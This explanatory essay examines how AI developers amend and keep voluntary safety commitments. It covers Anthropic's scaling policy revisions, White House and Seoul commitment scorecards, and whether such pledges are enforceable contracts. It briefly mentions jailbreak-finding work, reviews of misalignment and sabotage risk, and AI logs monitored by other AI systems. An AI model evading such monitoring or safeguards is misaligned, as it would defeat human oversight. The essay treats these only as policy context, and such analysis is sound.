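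Anthropic's recommendations differ most from its own plan on AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer show that nobody, even with a powerful state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also be able to stop its own chief executive from getting round the rules. Anthropic used to promise a result itself, but it now promises work towards one: ambitious security research, central logs of AI development that other AI systems check for problems, alignment tests, and better attacks on its own safeguards. It wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

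The additions have some substance. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution small. It has also met some of the Roadmap's goals. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the goal's original wording. The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it by 1 January 2027 and reported finishing in October 2026. Although the goal was soft, having a date and a test can make such a goal easier to check than a hard commitment that lacks them.

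The policy promises external reviewers wide freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, however, had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, though it did neither. Anthropic had not yet declared any model highly capable, so the policy's stricter terms probably did not apply, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

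### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the pause commitment. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so but will not necessarily delay anything.

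Under these provisions, Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the race people worry about most. It also has no duty to delay when it can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it says will be common.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 clause, its safeguards stay in place unless it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. If OpenAI then changes its safeguards, it must announce the change, keep them more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim. So if nobody knows how careful the rivals are, OpenAI's requirement still applies, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay never takes effect. Anthropic's 2024 footnote worked more like OpenAI's clause, but version 3.0 made the exception the default.

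OpenAI's version has its own weakness, since a company that only has to be a little safer than the worst developer could end up with very weak safeguards. Both companies also judge for themselves whether the conditions hold.

### The argument over version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine when the new version came out that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The policy's introduction expands on this argument, saying that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence anyone else. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

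Anthropic also had a practical difficulty. A RAND study on protecting models from theft had found that its highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became that dangerous, but they had not. The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have violated the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to spot than a rewrite.

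Holden Karnofsky argues that hard thresholds created enormous pressure to declare capabilities absent, which is a concern about honesty more than competition. If crossing a line means halting a product, everyone who judges whether the company has crossed it knows that a "yes" would stop the product. The risk that this sways their judgment is greatest when the evidence is unclear, as it was by early 2026. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, much as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had been similarly cautious about biological weapons, and applied ASL-3 safeguards while it was still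 unsure that its models needed them. So the old thresholds could work under uncertainty, at least while the precautions were manageable, but neither case tested what Anthropic would have done if caution had required a pause.

The obvious objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and anyone could foresee that it would still have them when the clause came to apply. If a company keeps such a promise while that is easy and withdraws it when keeping it is about to become hard, then on this view it only predicted what it would want to do and never made a commitment.

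Anthropic replies that the policy was always a "living document". This is true, and it shows that the company followed its own rules, but not that people should have expected this particular change. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests, but it calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite".

The charge that there was never a commitment goes too far, because the promise changed what Anthropic did for more than two years. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build the filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But the promise always depended on the board's willingness to keep it, and Anthropic's example could also lead its rivals to abandon their own promises.

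### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, was still the latest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Some of the changes tightened the policy. In version 3.2 Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, and in version 3.4 it agreed to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff, who could object if the public version hid too much, but now it has to share them with only 200 employees. A few changes did both. Version 3.3 raised the threshold for new biological weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It also lowered the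 scale of harm required, from catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 to ones at least comparable to it.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. In version 3.0 it was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1 Anthropic added another way to meet the threshold, with models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost. It also defined the doubling more carefully, as twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold, so two such years in one would mean growth of about 81-fold. In version 3.4 Anthropic added that progress must also be double the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from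 AI.

Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace by now without AI, but AI's help has kept it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which satisfies the version 3.1 comparison. It doesn't count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. The reason is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

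In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the Risk Report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. He adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, but in a case this close the exact wording could determine whether the models had crossed it.

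On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold after all, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The episode gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since Anthropic declared a threshold met once doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. It also gives Appendix A practical importance. If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, whether it must delay depends on how close it thinks its competitors are. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

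On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

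The pause is evidence against the cynical view that Anthropic dropped the 2023 clause because it would never slow down. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the new measures voluntary steps that "we hope to formalize over time", and two days later the policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest, so Anthropic can end the pause without amending its policy. Amodei also wrote that if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise is broader than the 2023 clause and much harder to check, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

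### Clarifying, amending and breaching

People who argue about whether a company "changed the rules" may mean either clarifying or amending them. A company clarifies a rule when it chooses between readings that the old wording already allowed. Readers of version 3.0 had noticed that doubling "AI progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic said that it meant progress itself. That was mostly a clarification, though the chosen reading is harder to satisfy and Anthropic acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog. In version 3.4, Anthropic amended the definition by excluding steady progress, which the earlier wording could have covered.

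Amending prospectively means changing a rule before it affects any particular model. Version 3.0 mostly fits, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. Critics knew the old promise was gone and could attack the new text on its merits.

An amendment just before a release that would breach the old text is more troubling, since the company gets the practical benefit of a breach without having one on its record. Anthropic came close to this in May 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came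 from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the older standard, so readers could not tell whether the release complied only because of the amendment.

A developer breaches its commitment when it fails to do what the text in force requires, and a later amendment doesn't undo the breach. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the longer interval may have been wise, but the tests were still late under the original rule.

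The amendment procedures do little to keep these acts apart. Anthropic's board still has only to consult the Trust, which can now veto a reviewer but not an amendment. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog, which means that it need give no advance notice at all. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The policy doesn't require reasons, though Anthropic usually gives them. The changelog lists five separate changes for version 3.4, but for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, it has one sentence and a link to the announcement. (Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for what the law requires, so amending this policy does not by itself change that one.)

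At OpenAI, management decides on changes after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the company committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Its competitor clause sets stricter conditions for lowering a safeguard under that clause, but OpenAI could amend the clause itself through the ordinary procedure. Anthropic's rule also has no waiting period, and it doesn't bar changes that affect a model ready for release. Its board could approve a weaker safeguard and the company could release a model that depended on the change the same day, without breaking the policy.

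## How far have AI developers kept their commitments?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers have kept their commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2024, the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what they had promised. Promises that named an amount or a date are easier to check, and companies kept several of those late or apparently not at all.

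### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House text had no test for whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues wrote one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording and set a criterion for each. One sentence about societal risks became four yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two coders independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it met the criterion. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

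At first the coders agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. That is modest, since two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Average scores for individual commitments varied just as much.

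| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

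The 92% score for watermarking is misleading. Only eight of the companies made models that produce images, video or sound, and the coders gave most of the others full marks because those companies had nothing to watermark. Those eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Ten companies scored zero on protecting them. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as both 23% and 17%, and the difference seems to come from Palantir, which they judged not to be a frontier developer. The average is 23% if Palantir gets full marks by default and 17% if it gets zero.

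### From a clause to a score

One of the three indicators for weight security shows how much the assessment depends on the coders' interpretation of a commitment. The companies promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To meet Wang and colleagues' criterion, a company must limit access to staff who need the weights for their role. The restriction must also apply specifically to the weights, so a general limit on who can see data or code does not count.

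The coders gave OpenAI a point for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic described access management tools in its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights, so it did not get the point. Microsoft got the point for strong access controls on its "AI technology" and for logging access requests, though the coders' note on Microsoft doesn't mention weights either.

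A stricter coder could have refused all three, because the promise was about who has access, and a system for authorising access does not show how many people have it. A more generous coder could have assumed that a company with a security standard for its models applies it to the weights. Anthropic would then have scored 25 out of 30, tying with OpenAI for first place.

Another indicator is based on the promise of a "robust insider threat detection program". Anthropic earned this point because its policy indicated that a programme existed. The criterion leaves out the word "robust", probably because the coders had no public evidence to judge robustness.

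Other criteria were demanding. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also scored zero for its two external exercises, whereas Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the external red-teaming point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge.

The researchers also had to choose a model to score for each company. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, and they withheld a point because its published safety tests did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Phi-4 is a small model, and the version of the commitments Microsoft signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. Microsoft may therefore have lost the point over a model its commitments did not cover.

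### What the scores leave out

A zero means the coders found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its promise without publishing evidence could still score zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security measures private. OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, but the coders cited an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests the company had at least begun such work.

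But secrecy probably doesn't explain all the low scores. For each weight-security indicator, at least one company met it based on public documents, so some disclosure is possible. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, work better when people know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Wang and colleagues also note that when MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 about their progress, the six that replied gave more evidence on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing or outside reporting.

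A company can earn a point for something it would have done without the commitments. Salesforce earned one for joining a task force against child abuse material in 2019, and Meta earned two for a climate partnership and a teaching programme from 2022, all of which predate the commitments. Other conduct came later but would very likely have happened anyway. For example, every company earned the point for reporting its model's capabilities, which companies do to attract customers.

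Wang and colleagues did not compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or with the signatories' own earlier conduct, so their scores cannot establish what the pledge changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Some of that gap arises because membership itself counted as evidence for two of the 30 indicators.

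### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", its name for the research that its 20% compute pledge was meant to support. It planned to spend the compute over four years. By May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

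Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that "we have a lot more to do". In August 2024 he described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Unlike the original pledge, this covers all safety work, so OpenAI could keep it by devoting a lot of computing power to filtering harmful content from its products and very little to superalignment. It may also be more generous in one way, because the original 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which has grown enormously since.

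The evidence that OpenAI abandoned its original promise is fairly strong, although it comes from a former employee and unnamed sources. OpenAI could argue that the four years do not end until July 2027, but it dissolved the team within a year, and its restatement suggests that it no longer regarded the money as reserved for that team's problem.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it carried out its commitments and whether outsiders took part in testing. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published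 a six-page card about three weeks after the release and added information about outside testing later in April.

In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say in advance when it would publish safety reports. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

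Neither pledge set a deadline for publishing a safety report after a release, so Google did not miss one. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the public could use this model for three weeks without a report. If a company can postpone its duty to report by calling a release "experimental", it can decide for itself when that duty begins.

### xAI and the Seoul deadline

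Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* pledged to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI published a draft that day. Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders, and xAI wrote that it applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months, but by the end of May it had neither published one nor publicly explained the delay. It published a more complete framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, and did not otherwise respond to the charge of lateness.

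This is the clearest breach of the three, because the pledge specified both a document and a date. The signatories had promised to use the framework to "demonstrate" how they met their other commitments, and a draft with placeholders cannot do that, even if it could be called a framework.

Other signatories also fell short. In February 2025 the Midas Project judged that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meta had published a framework a week before the summit, so the complaint about Meta must have concerned the framework's contents. Four more companies later signed, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still published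 no framework by November 2025. Based on a comparison of the signatories with the frameworks listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the eight were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax.

### The latest scorecards

Later reviews add less new evidence about compliance than they might appear to, because some use the same study. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review for governments, described companies' record on earlier commitments as inconsistent, strongest on content provenance and weakest on the security of model weights. It relied on a single study, apparently the one by Wang and colleagues, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites. According to Gallagher, the 2026 report found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that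 the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and outside checks on compliance remained limited.

Two other assessments cover something narrower or broader than whether companies kept their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on their general safety practices, using public evidence and a survey of the companies up to 3 June 2026.

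| Assessment | What it grades | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What safety frameworks commit companies to do | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

The graders disagree about which company is best, and even more about how highly to rate the top company. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, while the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a B- for its safety framework. One reason for the gap is that Stelling and colleagues expect the kind of assurance that a nuclear operator provides. By their standard, a company that copied the best practice of every rival would still score only 54%. Another reason is that Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two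 assessments. The panel's members may also have disagreed with one another, but the institute publishes only their average grades.

There is more agreement that some commitments have weakened over time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. The same four companies used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

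These grades don't directly measure whether companies keep their commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for safety frameworks, but only Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the same promise and still had no published framework in the July index, but got a D-. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although between those dates it withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

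## Are these commitments contracts?

AI developers' voluntary commitments are almost certainly not contracts on their own, because a contract requires more than a sincere promise and developers have usually made theirs without asking for anything in return. Vague wording is less of an obstacle than people tend to assume. American courts have enforced promises at least as vague as Anthropic's, and in one case calculated the promise's value in cents.

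US contract law comes mostly from judges' decisions. The standard summary is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1981. Courts often follow it, although no legislature enacted it. Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law* begins with the Restatement's first section, which defines a contract as a promise or set of promises that the law will enforce.

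Anthropic's 2023 pause clause, which committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, is a good test case. Suppose someone had sued in 2024, while the clause was still in force.

### A promise, and an offer to someone

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a person makes a promise by showing an intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, so that the other person is justified in thinking there is a commitment. The test is how others would reasonably understand the words. "We expect to pause" would be only a prediction, and "we plan to pause" only a statement of intention, which the developer may change.

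Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" and called the whole document a public commitment. It also described its forecasts of model capabilities as "not hard commitments", which implies that some of its other statements were hard commitments. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as a set of protocols "we are unilaterally adopting", which sounds more like an internal rule than a promise to anybody. But the next sentence mentions "our commitment to pause". The pause clause probably passes this test.

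Under section 21, a promise can bind a company that did not intend to create a legal duty, though a clear statement that the promise has no legal effect may prevent a contract. Trump's description of the 2026 White House Accord as "morally binding" might help the signatories argue that there was no contract, because it suggests that they and the president had a moral rather than legal obligation in mind.

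An offer is harder to find. It is a promise that invites the other person to make a deal by agreeing to it or by doing something. A company can make an offer to the whole world, and a court held in 1892 that the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had done so. The company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed, and caught influenza.

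The company told the English Court of Appeal that the advertisement was mere puffery, that it had made no agreement with Carlill, and that the terms were too vague because they didn't specify how long the protection lasted. The judges rejected all three arguments. The deposit showed that the company meant what it said, and Carlill had accepted the offer by using the ball, without needing to notify the company first. The judges differed on how long the protection lasted, but she won on any of their readings because she fell ill while still using the ball.

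John Leonard lost a similar case in 1999. A Pepsi commercial for a scheme that let customers exchange points for merchandise ended with a teenager landing a Harrier jet at his school, over the caption "7,000,000 Pepsi Points". Customers could buy points for ten cents each. Leonard sent in 15 points and a cheque for $700,008.50, and asked for the jet, which cost about $23 million. Judge Kimba Wood held that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial seriously, and that in any case it was not an offer, because it only sent viewers to a catalogue that did not include the jet. She distinguished Carlill's case because the smoke ball company had told readers exactly what to do to earn the reward.

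Anthropic was plainly more serious than Pepsi, but its pause clause gives readers nothing to do. Carlill, by contrast, had inhaled carbolic acid for six weeks or more at the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's request.

Cases about privacy policies are closer to the AI commitments, since a privacy policy is also a statement on a company's website about how it will behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA three months of passenger data for security research, despite a policy of not sharing such information. Hovland (2004), in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*, dismissed the passengers' claims. Internet Library reports that the judge held that "broad statements of company policy" on the website did not create a contract. He added that the passengers had neither claimed to have read the policy nor shown any loss that contract law compensates.

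Other judges have been more generous to plaintiffs. In a similar case against JetBlue, the court assumed that the airline's privacy policy was a contract, even though no passenger claimed to have read it. Goldman, in *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, notes that this contradicts *Dyer*, and thinks the court was right not to require passengers to have read the policy. The passengers still lost because they could not show the kind of loss that a contract claim requires. Companies can also avoid the question with a disclaimer. FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract?* describes a case in which a California federal court ruled that Delta owed a customer no contractual duty under its privacy policy, because Delta had written in the policy that it was not a contract. An AI developer could add the same disclaimer to its safety framework.

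### Something in return

Contract law doesn't usually enforce promises to make gifts. Under section 71 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, the person making a promise must seek something in exchange, and the other person must give it in return for the promise. This consideration can be a return promise or an act, and it can be worth very little.

The word "unilateral" can be confusing here because lawyers use "unilateral contract" to mean a promise exchanged for an act. The usual example is a reward for finding a lost dog. Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its policy unilaterally, meaning that it was acting alone, which is nearly the opposite of making a bargain.

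Anthropic benefited from the policy, presumably in reputation and recruitment. But a benefit counts as consideration only if the company sought it in exchange for its promise. Several groups could argue that they gave Anthropic what it sought in exchange.

Customers have the simplest argument. A bank that chose Claude over a rival model because of the pause clause might claim that its fees paid for the promise as well as the model. Anthropic would answer that the bank paid for access under a separate agreement, and such agreements commonly include a clause stating that they contain the entire deal. It could also quote its 2023 policy, under which the commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude" or its other existing products, apart from safety practices it already followed.

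Employees might argue that they joined or stayed because of the policy. Courts in many states enforce some promises in staff handbooks on the theory that employees accept them by continuing to work. Those promises mostly concern the employees' own jobs, such as a promise not to dismiss anyone without good cause. A promise to stop training a model concerns the company's product, and it would be quite hard to justify treating it as part of an engineer's pay.

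Rivals have a better argument that the Seoul commitments are a contract, because the companies signed them together. Each company's promise could be the consideration for the others', as when neighbours agree that each will contribute to a shared fence. But the companies must have made their promises in exchange for one another's, and signing the same text on the same day doesn't prove that. They also described the commitments as voluntary, not as a bargain, and no company reserved the right to enforce another's commitments.

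People who changed their plans because of a promise may have a claim without consideration, under a separate doctrine that protects reliance.

### Definite enough to enforce

Under section 33, the terms of a contract must be "reasonably certain", meaning that they allow a court to decide whether somebody has broken the contract and to choose an appropriate remedy. Verkerke, in *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, says a vague promise may fail either because the parties never meant to be bound or because the court has too little information to work out what they agreed.

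Parts of the 2023 policy were quite precise. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy if it succeeded at 50% of the listed tasks. Anthropic had to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines processing power with better training methods), and every three months to catch later improvements. If a test showed warning signs and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. A judge with access to the test results and training records could decide whether it had done so.

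The misuse threshold was looser, since it depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of a catastrophe, but courts often interpret words like "substantially." ASL-4 was a bigger problem because it had not been defined, so a judge in 2024 could not have compared a model with the standard or listed the safeguards the model needed. But Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in time was clear enough that a judge could easily have recognized a breach.

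A court would have difficulty finding a remedy for a breach of the clause. Contract damages normally put the other party where it would have been if the promisor had performed. If Anthropic had trained a model six months too early and nothing had gone wrong, its customers would have lost nothing that a court could measure, and would probably have got a better model sooner. A court could instead order Anthropic to pause, but judges hesitate to give orders that they would have to supervise, and under section 362 the terms must be certain enough to base an order on. The clause does at least specify that a pause ends when the safeguards are ready.

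### Illusory promises

If a baker promises to buy from a miller "as much flour as I feel like buying", the promise is illusory because the baker remains free to buy nothing. The miller can't sue if no order arrives. The miller's promise to supply the flour is also unenforceable, because the baker gave nothing in return for it.

Section 77 covers promises that give the promisor a choice. Suppose the baker promises either to buy a hundred sacks or to cancel. The promise is consideration only if each option would have been consideration by itself, or if there seems to be a substantial chance that events will rule out cancelling before the baker chooses. An unrestricted right to cancel commits the baker to nothing, so the promise is not consideration. If the baker can cancel only after thirty days' notice, and must keep buying until then, both options commit the baker to something and the promise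 is consideration.

The same test applies to Anthropic's right to amend its policy. In 2023 the company wrote that the policy "can and likely will be amended over time", so when its safeguards fell behind, it could either pause or change the policy and continue. To change the policy, Anthropic needed its board's approval and had to record the change before acting on it. Courts rarely ask whether consideration is adequate, so even these small burdens might keep the promise from being illusory.

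But the surviving promise is only that Anthropic will pause or first announce that it has changed its mind. Anthropic would have broken this promise if it had secretly trained a model past the threshold while the old text was still on its website. It could, however, have published an amendment in the morning and resumed training that afternoon without breaking the promise, unless some other rule limited how it could use its power to amend.

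Two doctrines can supply such a limit. One is the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which section 205 makes part of every contract. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could get leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because good faith required the developer to judge the leases honestly.

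The 2023 policy gave Anthropic similar discretion. If a test produced a warning, Anthropic could conclude that the test had been too cautious, design a new one, and resume training once it had updated the policy. If the policy had been a contract, Anthropic would have had to reach that conclusion honestly, and a memo showing that it considered the test sound but was close to its launch date would have been evidence of breach.

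The duty of good faith has limits, however. The singer Tom Waits's former production company sued Warner in the 1990s for refusing to license his recordings. Their contract let Warner market the music or, "at our election," refrain from doing so. A California appeals court held in 1995 that good faith could not override such an express choice when the production company had already received other consideration. A developer that writes "in our sole discretion" may therefore keep that discretion. The duty also applies only to people who already have a contract, so although it can save a weak promise in that contract, it can't turn a public statement into a contract.

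The other doctrine limits changes without notice. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website without telling an existing customer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the new terms did not bind him because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. In 2009, a federal judge in Texas went further and held Blockbuster's arbitration clause illusory because the company could change it at any time, even for disputes that had already begun.

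The California Supreme Court came closest to Anthropic's situation in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 Pacific Bell had told its managers that they would keep jobs with the company as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It withdrew the policy in 1992. The court held, by four votes to three, that a company could end a policy it had adopted unilaterally, even if the policy had become part of an employment contract and the condition for ending it had not occurred. The policy had to have no fixed duration, and the company had to end it after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees had already earned. The majority didn't think this power made the promise illusory, because Pacific Bell had to honour the policy until it withdrew it.

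If a court applied the same rule to the pause clause, the 29 months that Anthropic kept the promise in place would probably count as a reasonable time. But Anthropic announced the replacement on the day it took effect, whereas Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice. Even on these assumptions, which favor the plaintiff, a plaintiff would have won a few months' delay but could not have made Anthropic keep the clause.

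### Motorola's patent promises

Courts have nonetheless enforced vague public-spirited promises by technology companies, and for large sums. Phones and game consoles from different manufacturers work together because the manufacturers follow common technical standards. The organisations that write these standards sometimes include a technology that one company has patented. Every manufacturer then needs that company's permission, and the company can charge much more than its invention would have been worth if the standard had used something else.

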